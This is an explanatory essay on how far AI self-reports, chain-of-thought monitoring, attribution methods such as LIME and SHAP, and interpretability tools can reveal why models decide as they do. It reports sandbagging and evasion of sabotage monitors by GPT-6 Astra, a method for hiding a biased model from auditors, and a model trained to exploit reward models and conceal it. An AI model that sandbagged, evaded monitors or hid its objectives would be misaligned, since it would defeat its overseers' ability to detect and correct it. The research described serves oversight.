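Plunkett, Reddy and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Interpretability*, gave GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini preferences that no one could guess. They took 100 characters and assigned each one a type of choice. Macbeth, for example, was always choosing between two condos. Each type of choice involved five attributes, such as ceiling height and floor area, and for each attribute the researchers drew a random weight between −100 and +100. Macbeth's preferred condo was the one with the larger total

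w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + w₃x₃ + w₄x₄ + w₅x₅,

where each w is a weight and each x is the condo's (rescaled) value on that attribute. The models received further training on 50 choices per character, 5,000 in all. The weights never appeared in the training text, and since they were random, Macbeth was as likely to want low ceilings as high ones.

The researchers then had each model make 5,000 new choices and worked out from these how heavily it actually weighed each attribute. In separate conversations, they asked it to report those weights. The reported and actual weights had a correlation of 0.54 for GPT-4o and 0.50 for GPT-4o-mini, where 0 means no linear relationship and 1 a perfect one. Without the extra training, the correlations were 0.10 and −0.01, so common sense about condos doesn't explain the result. The models also couldn't have inferred the weights by rereading their choices, because these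 were in other conversations.

A correlation of 0.54 means that the reports accounted for only about 29% of the variation in the actual weights. When the researchers trained the models on examples of accurate reports, the correlations rose to about 0.75. Plunkett and colleagues take no position on whether the models introspect. Training on the choices may also have taught the models to give matching descriptions of themselves, without those descriptions drawing on the process that produced the choices. Even so, the reports carried information about how the models decided, so it is wrong to claim that all self-reports are worthless.

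### Reports of internal states

Szeider tested models' reports of their own states by having four models submit data to a validator that rejected every attempt for a new reason. With every tool call, the model had to rate its own strain from 1 (at ease) to 7 (maximum distress). In some runs, the model could also call a tool described as clearing internal caches and returning the system to a neutral state, but the tool only returned a message that the reset was complete. In other runs, the extra tool only reported that the system was working normally. Since every submission failed, a rating that tracked the task should not have fallen.

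After the "reset", the ratings fell by 1.17 points on average:

| Model | Change in rating after the "reset" tool | Change after the neutral tool |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | −0.38 (64 uses) | −0.08 (59 uses) |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | −1.48 (31 uses) | 0.00 (10 uses) |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | −1.52 (29 uses) | −0.30 (11 uses) |
| Grok 4 | −1.38 (159 uses) | −0.57 (48 uses) |

The models chose when to call the tools, so they may have called the "reset" when their ratings were at a peak and about to fall anyway. The comparison with the neutral tool rules this out reasonably well overall, but Claude and Gemini called the neutral tool only 10 and 11 times, and for GPT-5.1 the difference between the tools is not statistically significant. Szeider's statement that all four models failed is therefore a little too strong. The tool's description mattered more than the message it returned. An explicit instruction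 to ignore such wording did not remove the effect in Gemini or Grok, while Claude responded by never calling the tool.

Szeider offers two readings. The models may have written ratings that suited the description without anything relevant changing inside them. Or the description may have changed how the models processed the task, and the ratings faithfully reported that change, much as a patient who takes a sugar pill may truly feel less pain. The experiment can't show which reading is right, because the researchers held the task fixed and had no measure of the models' internal state. On either reading, a model's statement that it feels confident or stuck is poor evidence of how its work is going, but the statement is unfaithful only on the first.

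### Unfaithful but informative

In the 2024 post *the case for CoT unfaithfulness is overstated*, the blogger nostalgebraist argued that people conclude far too much from results like these. Researchers usually don't know a model's actual reasoning, so they can't check directly whether a text reflects it. Instead, they test whether the answer depends on anything besides the text. An accurate account can fail this test, because on an easy question the model may settle the answer at once and then correctly explain why.

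Some tests also put the model in the odd position of answering after its reasoning has been altered. In *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, Lanham, Chen and colleagues (2023) altered the chain of thought, for example by inserting mistakes, and checked whether the answer changed. nostalgebraist compares this to a machine that takes over a person's voice, makes them say that everyone in France speaks Italian, and returns control just before they name the language of Paris. A person who then says "French" would count as unfaithful on this test, because the answer contradicts what the machine made them say. Larger models scored worse, but Lanham and colleagues thought this might be because larger models can answer more questions without the chain of thought.

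The most important part of the argument is that a model can do only a limited amount of calculation before it writes the next token. If a hard problem needs many steps, each depending on the one before, the intermediate results have to pass through the written text, where people can read them. nostalgebraist adds that researchers accept similar flaws in other tools. When they alter a feature found by a sparse autoencoder, later parts of the network sometimes compensate and the output stays the same, but researchers still study internals.

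This is a good answer to anyone who thinks there is no point in reading a chain of thought. It is less effective against the later studies by Anthropic and by Arcuschin and colleagues, which did not alter the model's text and still found that it omitted things that had changed the answer. nostalgebraist has also withdrawn the post's account of Turpin's experiment, but stands by the conclusions. The point about hard problems still holds, and Anthropic's researchers say much the same in their caveats. A model can easily follow a hint without mentioning it, but working out a long plan to sabotage a piece of software is much harder without writing any of it down.

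That is why many safety researchers care more about monitorability than faithfulness. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025) reports that reading the chain of thought can be far more effective than watching a model's actions and outputs alone. The accompanying paper, *Monitoring Monitorability*, reports that longer chains are generally easier to monitor. So a model can fail the hint test most of the time and still be fairly easy to monitor.

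### Monitorability in late 2026

The optimistic case has since weakened. In March 2026, OpenAI's *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that’s good* treated models' limited control as reassuring, because a model that can't control its chain of thought will find it hard to hide anything there. Six months later, OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) for its new flagship model, GPT-6 Astra, reported that Astra was harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra controlled its chain of thought better and was less likely to include incriminating information in it. When testers pushed it to evade monitoring, it could deliberately underperform in evaluations without being detected, and it sometimes got past OpenAI's internal monitors on sabotage tasks.

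OpenAI stresses that the findings about evasion come largely from tests in which people told the model to evade. It found no sign that Astra hides reasoning in coded text, and it reports that Astra breaks safety restrictions less often than Sol. But *Astra Is Hard to Monitor* quotes passages showing that monitorability also declined in OpenAI's standard evaluations. The model card calls the decline "a substantial decrease", according to The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model*.

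Part of the worry is about Astra's use of looped transformers, which run activations through the same layers repeatedly and so can do more calculation before writing anything. The experts who spoke to Fortune (2026) worried less about Astra itself than about other companies adopting the technique and extending it until nobody could read the reasoning steps at all. Such a change would undermine nostalgebraist's argument, which depends on long reasoning having to go through the text.

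Later evidence mostly points the same way. In November, OpenAI researchers studied how much models can work out without a chain of thought and how well they can control one. Both are imperfect proxies for monitorability, but OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) reports that together they suggest more capable models will be harder to monitor. In a passage quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, OpenAI acknowledges that GPT-6.2 Astra is better than its predecessor, GPT-6 Astra, at evading chain-of-thought monitoring in some tests. Mowshowitz notes that monitors who see both the text and the actions can still catch particular attempts at sabotage or escape.

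A monitor doesn't always catch more violations when it can also read a model's chain of thought. Exame describes a simulation by the UK's AI Security Institute in which GPT-6.2 Astra checked records of violations committed by GPT-6 Astra. The monitor missed 19% of the violations when it saw only the actions, and 51% when it also saw the full chain of thought. Perhaps the chain of thought included innocent-sounding reasons for the violations, but OpenAI's documentation doesn't explain the difference or give the number of records, so the result deserves caution.

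The decline may be partly reversible. *Monitorability Is Trainable* (Bakker and Anwar, 2026) describes an extra training stage that rewards a model when its chain of thought carries information about its output. Monitorability improved in all three test models whose chains of thought had become harder to monitor. Nobody has yet shown that the method works on a model like Astra.

### The strongest claim the evidence supports

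Nearly all of these experiments are behavioural. Researchers changed prompts, counted mentions and compared answers. Arcuschin and colleagues also ran a side experiment with probes, which suggested that a model's lean towards yes or no is partly present in its activations before the reasoning begins. Other researchers have checked Claude's account of how it adds two numbers against its internals. But the hint experiments did not examine the models' internals or test whether anyone could, so their percentages would have been the same however well researchers understood Claude 3.7 Sonnet's internals.

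At most, this evidence shows that language models, including reasoning models from several companies, sometimes give convincing accounts that omit or misstate what changed their answers, and that a reader often can't tell from the text alone when this has happened. The rate varies enormously with the model, the task and the method of counting. This is enough reason not to use a self-report as the only evidence for why a model decided something, so the bank shouldn't copy the sentence about missed payments into a refusal letter without checking it. But it doesn't justify ignoring self-reports, which can reveal real preferences and expose misconduct that a monitor would otherwise miss.

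## What is wrong with post-hoc attribution, and what does that show?

The bank could check the model's sentence about missed payments by scoring the words of the application, because attribution methods don't ask the model for its reasons. Neither LIME nor SHAP assumes any knowledge of the model's inner workings, as Slack, Hilgard and colleagues (2019) note in *Fooling LIME and SHAP*. Saliency maps do use the weights, to calculate gradients, but they don't use the model's account of itself either. If the model gave a false reason after every refusal, the scores would stay the same. The hint experiments and the other evidence against self-reports therefore don't count against attribution, which has problems of its own. (If a user asks a chatbot which words influenced it most, the reply is a self-report, even if it comes as a neat list of percentages.)

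### How each method produces a score

Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, introduced LIME. To explain one decision about a text, LIME deletes random selections of words, runs the model on each altered copy and records the output. It then looks for a weighted sum of the words that reproduces these outputs as closely as possible, by minimising

Σ π(z) × [f(z) − g(z)]²

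where z is an altered copy, f(z) is the model's output on it, g(z) is the weighted sum's prediction, and π(z) is a number that is larger for copies closer to the original. LIME also limits how many words the sum may use. The weights in the sum are the scores.

Ribeiro and colleagues acknowledged two limits of LIME from the start. It scores regions of an image, so it cannot show that a model labelled a photograph "retro" because the whole picture was sepia. It also approximates the model with a weighted sum, which may fit badly if the model's behaviour is highly non-linear even close to the original input, though the analyst can measure how bad the fit is.

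SHAP, which Lundberg and Lee (2017) presented in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, uses the Shapley value, a rule from game theory for dividing a team's winnings among its members. Imagine that the inputs arrive one at a time, and that each gets credit for the change in the output when it arrives. The credit depends on which inputs are already there, so the rule averages over every possible order. With n inputs, the score of input i is

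φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! × (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ f(S ∪ {i}) − f(S) ]

The sum runs over every set S of the other inputs, and |S| is the number of inputs in S. The first bracket is the share of orders in which exactly the members of S arrive before i. The second is the change in the output when i joins them. Lundberg and Lee showed that, among methods that add up a score for each input, only this rule has three properties they consider desirable. One is that the scores add up to the difference between the model's output and its average output.

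A model can't run on an application with missing inputs, so SHAP fills the gaps with values from other applications, often assuming that the inputs are independent of each other. The number of possible sets of inputs doubles with each extra input and passes a million at 20, so SHAP usually estimates the scores from a sample.

The simplest saliency map scores each input, such as a pixel, by its gradient, which measures how much the output changes when that input changes slightly. One variant multiplies the gradient by the input. Another, Integrated Gradients, adds up gradients along a path from a blank input to the real one.

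### A function that anyone can understand

Suppose a function outputs 1 if either of its two inputs is 1, and both inputs are 1. The obvious way to score the inputs is to remove each in turn by setting it to 0. Removing either one alone doesn't change the output, so this leave-one-out method gives both inputs a score of 0.

The Shapley rule instead gives each input a score of ½ × 1 + ½ × 0 = 0.5, because each is added first in half of the orders. The input added first raises the output from 0 to 1, and the second changes nothing. If LIME may use both inputs, its scores fall between 0 and 0.5, depending on how much less weight it gives to copies further from the original.

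The methods give different scores for a function that the reader understands completely, so disagreement between attributions doesn't show that a mechanism is unintelligible. The scores differ because they measure different things. Suppose the bank refuses anyone who has missed a payment or lives in a poor district, and the applicant meets both conditions. She can correctly conclude from the zeros that fixing only one of the two won't get her the loan, and a regulator can use the scores of 0.5 to correctly identify the district as one of the grounds for refusal.

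A reader can't tell from either pair of numbers that one ground is enough for a refusal. The Shapley scores would also be 0.5 each if the bank refused only applicants who fitted both descriptions, and in that case fixing either problem would get her the loan.

The same happens in a model that just adds up weighted inputs. The gradient for income is the weight on income. The SHAP score, if the inputs are independent, is that weight multiplied by the difference between this applicant's income and the average. An applicant with an exactly average income gets a SHAP score of 0 for income, even if income has the largest weight in the model.

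### Disagreement in practice

Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022), in *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, interviewed 25 data scientists who used these tools at work. Twenty-two almost always used several methods on the same prediction, and twenty-one often found that the methods disagreed. One recalled a loan refusal where bankruptcy counted towards the refusal in one explanation and against it in another.

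The researchers then compared six methods on tables, text and images. On a small neural network that sorted news sentences by topic, most pairs of methods gave the same rank to fewer than a tenth of their top 11 words. On images, LIME and a version of SHAP agreed closely when both scored large regions, with a rank correlation of 0.90. Integrated Gradients and SmoothGrad, which averages gradients over noisy copies of the image, had a rank correlation of 0.001 when they scored single pixels. In a separate online study, 86% of responses showed that practitioners either settled such conflicts with an arbitrary rule, such as picking a favourite method, or didn't know how to settle them.

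That is a serious practical problem, and studies like this are why Pérez-Cruz and colleagues urge bank supervisors to be cautious. But the methods also disagreed about logistic regression, which passes a weighted sum through a fixed curve and is about as easy to understand as a model can be. Krishna and colleagues found similar or stronger disagreement for neural networks, and suggest that it may grow with a model's complexity. It also seemed to grow with the number of inputs, so strong disagreement is at best a rough sign that a model is complicated.

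### Maps that barely depend on the model

In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) tested whether a saliency map depends on the model at all. In one test, they replaced a trained image classifier's weights with random numbers, layer by layer from the output back, and compared the maps before and after. In the other, they shuffled the training labels and trained a network until it had memorised more than 95% of the wrong labels. A map that explains what a network has learned should look very different after either change.

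Plain gradients and GradCAM, which uses gradients at a late layer of the network, passed both tests. Guided Backpropagation, which discards negative values while it calculates the gradient, failed. Its maps hardly changed even when all the weights were random, and they looked much like the output of an edge detector, a simple program that outlines shapes without any training. Integrated Gradients gave a mixed result. With the upper layers randomised, the positive and negative scores no longer matched the original ones, but a person could still make out the bird, so anyone who judged the map by eye could have taken it for a good explanation.

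*Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) disputes part of this, reporting that the results depend on the images used. When each image contained several objects and only one determined the label, Guided Backpropagation passed as well as plain gradients did. The case against Guided Backpropagation is therefore less settled than the original paper suggests. The test is still in use. *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025) applied it to an image-classifying transformer, and other researchers have tried randomisation on sparse autoencoders. Passing the test shows that the scores depend on the weights, but not whether they rank the inputs correctly.

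### Explanations from someone with an interest

Slack and colleagues showed how a dishonest company could hide a biased model from LIME and SHAP, which test a model on artificial cases that often look unlike real ones. The researchers wrote a rule that decided purely by race (or, for German credit data, by gender). They then trained a detector to distinguish real cases from artificial ones. Their program applied the biased rule to cases that looked real and a harmless rule to the rest.

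LIME was easy to fool. When the harmless rule used a single feature, that feature took the top rank from race in every test case on two datasets about crime, and from gender in 91% of cases on the credit data. With SHAP, the disguise worked in 84% to 100% of cases, and in only 67% and 71% on the crime datasets when the harmless rule used two features. The programs built to fool SHAP also matched the biased rule on only 75% to 91% of real cases, so the disguise changed some of the decisions it was meant to protect. The introduction to the paper claims that the explanations didn't flag the sensitive attribute in any test case, which is too strong for SHAP. Still, a company could clearly use this trick to get past an auditor who relied on either tool. (*SHLIME*, from 2025, is an attempt at a defence.)

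The attributions failed here on a program simple enough to describe in two sentences. An auditor who could read the code would have found the rule about race almost immediately.

*Post-Hoc Explanations Fail to Achieve their Purpose in Adversarial Contexts* (Bordt, Finck and colleagues, 2022) distinguishes cooperative settings, such as a team debugging its own model, from adversarial ones, such as an applicant contesting a bank's refusal. In an adversarial setting, the bank may not need to cheat, because it can choose the combination of explanation method, settings, reference data and exact model that gives the least contestable explanation. On one medical dataset, two very different models agreed on 94% of predictions, but SHAP gave different reasons for a case on which they agreed. On another, the SHAP explanations for a classifier with 96% accuracy were hard to tell from those for the same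 classifier trained on random labels. These examples illustrate the applicant's difficulty but don't measure how often it arises.

Bordt and colleagues go further and write that a "true internal reason" for a complicated model's decision generally does not exist, which would threaten much more than attribution if true. But their argument is only that there is no mathematically unique way to say how much each input contributed. The two-input function has no unique division of credit either, yet "either one is enough" describes it completely and correctly. A large network may have no description that short, but to find out, researchers would have to examine the network, and comparing SHAP with LIME doesn't do that. Barez and colleagues' survey of research on internals likewise lists input attribution separately from probing and mechanistic methods.

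The best-known conclusion from problems like these is Cynthia Rudin's, who in 2019 urged people to stop explaining black-box models for high-stakes decisions and to use interpretable models instead. As Slack and colleagues summarise her argument, post-hoc explanations aren't necessarily faithful to the model, and they present correlations rather than information about the original computation. Her argument is about which model to deploy. It requires that post-hoc explanations be a poor substitute for an interpretable model and that an interpretable model be available, but not that nobody could ever work out how a neural network reaches its outputs. A bank that decides loans from a table of 20 numbers can probably follow Rudin's advice, but a firm that needs a system to read and write free text will find it much harder.

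### What the impossibility theorems assume

Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, proved the most general result, which covers methods that are complete and linear, including SHAP and Integrated Gradients. A method is complete if its scores add up to the model's output minus the model's average output over a set of baseline examples. It is linear if, for any model that adds up a separate function of each input, each input's score depends only on that input's function.

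The theorem also assumes that the models are flexible enough to show the behaviour in question near one input and behave differently elsewhere, as neural networks of moderate size can. It further assumes that some of the baseline examples lie outside the neighbourhood the user cares about.

Suppose the user wants to know whether a slightly higher income would raise or lower the applicant's chances, and has only the scores to go on. Any rule for deciding between the two answers has a sensitivity and a specificity, which are the rates at which it gets each answer right in the worst case. Under these assumptions,

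specificity ≤ 1 − sensitivity

so the two rates can't add up to more than 1, which anyone could achieve by tossing a coin.

A model with income as its only input shows why. Completeness forces the score for income to equal the model's output for this applicant minus the average output. If her chance of approval is 0.7 and the average is 0.4, the score is 0.3. But with those same two numbers, the chance of approval could be either rising or falling with income at her income level. The proof builds pairs of models like this, with the same score and opposite behaviour.

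The guarantee concerns worst-case models, which training might never produce, so Bilodeau and colleagues also tested neural networks trained on five tabular datasets and three image datasets. In almost every experiment, SHAP and Integrated Gradients were close to guessing when used to predict whether raising an input would raise the output and whether the output was sensitive to that input. Plain gradients and LIME did much better on some of the tabular datasets, but no method beat guessing on the image datasets. The theorem is general, but the networks were small, so the experiments are only limited evidence about large models.

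The remedy in the same paper is to define the question precisely and then run the model many times. With ten inputs and a model whose output can't change too abruptly, about 20,000 runs would detect more than 90% of real sensitivities with no false alarms. Bilodeau and colleagues conclude that the goals of interpretability "are not impossible to achieve", so their title doesn't support the claim that AI internals cannot be understood.

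*The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) adds a theorem that no ranking of strongly correlated inputs, such as income and savings, can be faithful, stable and complete at once, because equally accurate models may rely on different members of a correlated group. A proof-checking program has verified the reasoning, but it can't establish how well the assumptions fit a particular bank's data. The theorem is a good reason to distrust a ranking meant to hold for every model trained on the same data. A bank can still test what its own deployed model does.

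### Where attribution is useful

An example from Ribeiro and colleagues is still a good case for using these methods. Their classifier sorted online posts into those about Christianity and those about atheism, with 94% accuracy on posts it had not seen in training. LIME's short list of scores revealed a flaw that the accuracy figure did not show. The classifier relied on words such as "Posting" and "Host", which come from message headers. The researchers could check this against the data, where "Posting" appeared in 22% of the training examples, and 99% of those were in the atheism class.

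The scores were useful there because they suggested something the researchers could verify independently. *Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) recommends a similarly modest role for explanations, as one signal alongside other debugging and validation. It also proposes training models so that different explainers agree more often, which would spare users some confusion but wouldn't by itself make the explanations right. Bordt and colleagues criticize post-hoc methods but accept that they have many uses in cooperative settings.

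In the bank's case, the analyst whose scores put the district at 0.45 should change the district and run the model again. Bordt and colleagues regard this as an argument against explanations, since an examiner who can test decisions directly hardly needs them. Their argument is fair when there are only a few inputs to test. When there are hundreds, the scores can save a lot of work as a rough guide to what to test first, as long as the analyst doesn't treat a low score as proof that an input is harmless.

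It is less clear how far these findings apply to large language models, since none of the experiments described here used one. The closest was the news classifier in Krishna and colleagues' study, which read sentences of about 44 words. A prompt can contain thousands of words, deleting some of them may leave text unlike anything the model normally processes, and a long answer gives the analyst many outputs to explain. The published error rates therefore can't be used as estimates for GPT-6 Astra or Claude.

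Changing an input and rerunning the model works on large language models, and the hint experiments depend on it. Some of the best evidence against self-reports therefore comes from comparing inputs with outputs, and the failures of SHAP and LIME are no reason to distrust that comparison.

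## How do researchers study a model's internals without asking it?

*Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai et al., 2025) describes two ways to study a model's internals. One is to pick a concept, such as "poor district", and look for it in the network. The other, called reverse engineering, is to break the network into parts, form a hypothesis about what each part does and test it. Probes belong to the first approach, and sparse autoencoders and attribution graphs belong mostly to the second. Activation patching can test the results of either.

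### Training a probe

To train her probe for "poor district", the bank's researcher runs the model on several thousand applications, records the activation at the same layer and position each time, and labels each one "poor" or "not poor" from official statistics. She sets some of the applications aside and trains a classifier on the rest. The classifier multiplies each number in the activation by a weight, adds up the results and a constant called the bias, and turns this score into a probability:

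score = w · h + b

probability = 1 / (1 + e^(−score))

Here h is the activation, w the list of weights and b the bias. Training adjusts w and b until the probabilities match the labels as well as possible. She then tests the probe on the applications she set aside, to see whether it works on cases it wasn't trained on.

A real activation contains thousands of numbers, but this example uses two. If the activation is (2, −1), the weights are (1.5, 0.5) and the bias is −1, the score is 1.5 × 2 + 0.5 × (−1) − 1 = 1.5. The probability is about 0.82, so the probe classifies the district as poor. The calculation doesn't use anything the model writes about the district, so the score would still be 1.5 if the model's output denied that it had considered the address.

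A successful probe doesn't show that the model uses the information the probe detects. Barez and colleagues explain in their survey that an activation can contain information left over from earlier processing that no later layer reads. The probe may also have detected something correlated with the property, such as low income, rather than the property itself. A probe can also fail when the information is present, because the information may be in a form too complicated for the probe to detect.

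### Checking that the probe hasn't done the work itself

A probe is itself a trained model, and its success may come from its own ability to memorise. *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (Hewitt and Liang, 2019) rejects an older comparison of probes to thermometers and instead compares them to craftspeople, whose results depend on their skill as well as their materials.

Their remedy is the control task, which *Designing and Contextualising Probes for African Languages* (2025) applies to parts of speech. The researchers give every word in the vocabulary a random part of speech, so that "walk" might become an adverb, and relabel the whole text to match. A probe can learn these labels only by memorising which word has which label. The probe's selectivity is its accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task.

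The bank's researcher could assign each district a random label and use it in every application from that district. If her probe scored 90% on poverty and 85% on the random labels, it would probably have learned little more than the names of the districts. If it still scored 90% on poverty but only 55% on the random labels, she would have much better evidence that the activations represent poverty. She should also keep the probe simple. Hewitt and Liang found that simple probes were more selective than multi-layer ones at similar accuracy. Barez and colleagues cite a result in which a sufficiently complex mapping seemed to find a chosen algorithm even in a network with random weights.

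A control task helps only if it accounts for the shortcut the probe might take. In *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026), probes predict whether patching in an activation from a chain of thought will succeed. Patching succeeds more often with activations from early in the chain, so a probe could do well just by detecting an activation's position. The researchers therefore trained control probes on labels shuffled among activations from the same position. All 50 real probes beat these controls, by an average of 0.28 for one model and 0.26 for the other, on a scale where guessing scores 0.5 and perfect ranking scores 1.

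### Does the model use the information?

To find out, researchers have to change the activation and see what happens to the output. In amnesic probing, they remove the part of the activation that the probe reads, and then let the model carry on:

h′ = h − [(h · w) / (w · w)] × w

In the example above, h · w and w · w both equal 2.5, so the researcher subtracts w once and gets (0.5, −1.5). The weighted sum is now 1.5 × 0.5 + 0.5 × (−1.5) = 0. The same procedure would make it 0 for every other application, so the probe can no longer distinguish between districts. If the model then stops refusing applicants it used to refuse, the removed information probably contributed to the refusals.

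Barez and colleagues point out that the removal may be imperfect. It may leave some of the information behind or remove other information too, so a change in the output doesn't quite prove that the model used the information. This is why Li and colleagues also removed random directions for comparison in the experiment on code with security flaws. If the output stays the same, the model may have a second copy of the information elsewhere.

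Researchers can also add a direction to a model's activations, a method called steering. In a well-known example, they average the activations on harmful requests that the model refuses and subtract the average on prompts that it answers. Adding or removing the resulting direction while the model runs can strongly change how often it refuses. This is good evidence that the direction influences refusals, but Barez and colleagues warn that steering can work through unintended pathways, so it doesn't explain how the model normally comes to refuse.

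### Activation patching

Patching replaces an activation with one the model produced on another input. *From Early Encoding to Late Suppression* (2026), a study of how models count letters, uses pairs of prompts such as "The number of a's in apple is" and the same sentence with "ada" in place of "apple". The correct answers are 1 and 2.

*Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* (2023) describes the procedure as three runs. In the clean run, the model processes the "apple" prompt and the researchers save its activations. In the corrupted run, it processes the "ada" prompt. In the patched run, it processes the "ada" prompt again, but the researchers replace one activation with its counterpart from the clean run. In each run, they subtract the model's logit for "2" from its logit for "1". Logits are the raw scores that the model converts into probabilities.

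Suppose that the difference is 4 in the clean run, −1 in the corrupted run and 3 in the patched run. The share of the effect that the patch restored is

(patched − corrupted) / (clean − corrupted) = (3 − (−1)) / (4 − (−1)) = 4/5 = 80%

One activation has therefore carried over most of what distinguishes "apple" from "ada" for this purpose. *Investigating the Indirect Object Identification circuit in Mamba* (2024) notes that such scores can fall outside the range from 0 to 1. Here, a patched difference of 5 would give 120%, and a difference of −2 would give −20%, because the patch would have pushed the model further from the clean answer.

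The result also depends on the measure used. If "1" and "2" were the only possible answers, the probability of "1" would be about 0.98 in the clean run, 0.27 in the corrupted run and 0.95 in the patched run. Measured by probability, the same patch would restore 96% of the effect. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (2024) recommends including a measure such as the difference in logits, because probabilities exaggerate effects near a threshold and hide them elsewhere.

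The direction of the patch also affects what it shows. Putting a clean activation into the corrupted run tests whether that activation is sufficient to restore the behaviour, while putting a corrupted activation into the clean run tests whether the original was necessary. The two tests can give different results. If two parts of a network each carry the letter count and either one is enough, restoring one of them brings the answer back, but damaging one of them changes nothing. If the network needs both, the results are reversed. A researcher who patches in only one direction could easily miss parts of a mechanism.

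### Sparse autoencoders

Researchers using probes and patches must decide what to look for and where. That choice is harder because many neurons, the individual numbers in a layer, respond to several unrelated things. *Mechanistic Interpretability for AI Safety* (Bereska and Gavves, 2024) gives the example of a neuron that responds to both cats and cars. The leading explanation is superposition, the hypothesis that a network represents more features than it has neurons by giving each feature a direction that overlaps slightly with the others.

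Suppose, for example, that a layer has only two numbers to represent three features. It gives them the directions (1, 0), (−0.5, 0.87) and (−0.5, −0.87), which are spread evenly around a circle. If only the first feature is active, with strength 2, the activation is (2, 0). Measuring this along the three directions gives 2, −1 and −1. If the network then sets negative values to zero, it recovers the correct strengths of 2, 0 and 0. But if the first two features are both active with strength 2, the same procedure gives 1, 1 and 0, so the network underestimates both. Superposition therefore works best when few features are active at once. This seems a reasonable assumption about text, since most passages have nothing to do with cats, cars or loan applications.

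A sparse autoencoder tries to recover the features from the activations. In the standard design, it calculates a long list of feature strengths f from the activation h, sets the negative ones to zero, and uses the list to rebuild the activation as h′. Training minimises

|h − h′|² + λ × (f₁ + f₂ + … )

The first term penalises errors in the rebuilt activation. The second penalises feature strengths, so the autoencoder learns to use only a few features at a time. λ sets the balance between the two. Researchers don't specify which concepts the autoencoder should find.

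Researchers then read passages on which a feature is strongly active and, often with help from language models, give it a label such as "Texas". The label is a guess, and the feature may be a product of the method, since sparse autoencoders trained on the same activations can yield different features. Researchers test the label by steering with the feature and checking whether the output changes as the label implies.

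### Attribution graphs

A list of features doesn't show how one leads to another. Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues traced these links in Claude 3.5 Haiku in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), the study that Pérez-Cruz and colleagues described to bank supervisors. They first trained a relative of the sparse autoencoder, with 30 million features, to imitate the model's perceptron layers. They then replaced those layers with the imitation, which gave them a second model with more readable parts. For a given prompt, they calculated how strongly each feature influenced later features and the output, removed the minor influences, and grouped related features by hand.

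One prompt was "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", which the model completes with "Austin". The graph had a path from "Dallas" to "Texas", which together with "capital" led to "Austin". It also had a direct path from "Dallas" to "Austin".

Because the graph describes the imitation, Lindsey and colleagues tested the graph's accuracy on the original model. When they suppressed the "Dallas" features, the "Texas" features weakened and the model named other state capitals. When they replaced the "Texas" features with "California" features from a similar prompt about Oakland, the model answered "Sacramento". This second result is especially convincing because someone who had misunderstood the features would have been unlikely to predict Sacramento.

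An attribution graph still leaves out a great deal:

- The imitation is imperfect. Lindsey and colleagues add "error nodes" for the difference between it and the original, but nobody can interpret these nodes.
- The graph takes the attention patterns from the original model as given. It shows what information moved between positions in the text, but not why attention moved it there.
- Pruning and grouping simplify the graph further, and the grouping involves personal judgement.
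- Each graph covers one prompt, so the same question in different words may need another graph.

Lindsey and colleagues say that their graphs gave them satisfying insight into about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and that even the successful cases capture only a small fraction of the mechanisms involved. They present these cases as proof that certain mechanisms exist, and acknowledge that the selection is biased. Their follow-up tests hold the activations in earlier layers fixed, which guarantees some of the agreement between graph and model. They therefore put most weight on changes in the model's actual output, where agreement isn't guaranteed.

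### How Claude adds 36 and 59

Researchers used the same tools to find a calculation that the model described wrongly. Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59 using two paths at once. One path estimates the size of the answer, with features for adding a number near 36 to a number near 60 and for a sum near 92. The other finds the last digit, using a feature that is active when a number ending in 6 is added to a number ending in 9 and that leads to a sum ending in 5. Together, the two paths give 95.

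When Lindsey and colleagues asked the model how it had got the answer, it wrote that it had added 6 and 9 to make 15, carried the 1, and then added the tens, which is the schoolbook method. Their graph for the answer in that conversation contained the same kinds of features and the same two paths as before. They suggest that the model learned to explain addition by imitating explanations in its training text, but learned to add by a separate process.

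Academic citations provide evidence that the last-digit feature has this role. The feature was also active in citations where adding the volume number to the year before the journal was founded gives the year of publication. In one citation the correct year was 1995. When the researchers replaced the feature with one for adding two numbers that end in 9, the model changed its prediction to 1998, which has the last digit implied by the new feature's label.

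The internals can also reveal steps that the model doesn't mention. Before Claude writes the second line of a rhyming couplet, features for a possible final word such as "rabbit" are sometimes active, and altering them changes how the line ends. Lindsey and colleagues found such planning in about half of the poems they examined.

In another case, the model's explanation matched its internals. The prompt described a pregnant patient with high blood pressure, and the model suggested asking about visual disturbances. Features for pre-eclampsia, a dangerous complication of pregnancy, were active even though the prompt never used the word. When the researchers suppressed these features, the model suggested asking about loss of appetite instead. The model had given pre-eclampsia as the reason for its original suggestion, so its self-report was correct on this point. The experiment was a far better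 reason to believe the self-report than its medical plausibility.

### An audit for a hidden objective

In 2025 Samuel Marks and colleagues tested whether investigators could discover an objective that a model had learned to hide. They trained a model to exploit systematic biases in reward models, programs that score a language model's answers during training, and to hide this. Four human teams then investigated the model, according to *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism* (Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues, 2025).

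Three of the teams had the model's weights and training data, and all three identified the objective. The fourth could only prompt the model and read its replies, and it failed. The model had been deliberately trained to conceal the objective, so asking it was a poor strategy.

The audit is weaker evidence for interpretability than its score suggests, though it is often cited as a success for the field. The successful teams used sparse autoencoders, but they also searched the training data and ran behavioural tests. Because there were only four teams, and two kinds of access varied together, nobody can say how much studying the internals contributed. Sheshadri and colleagues have since released a replica of the model and its datasets so that others can compare auditing techniques.

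### Probes for deception

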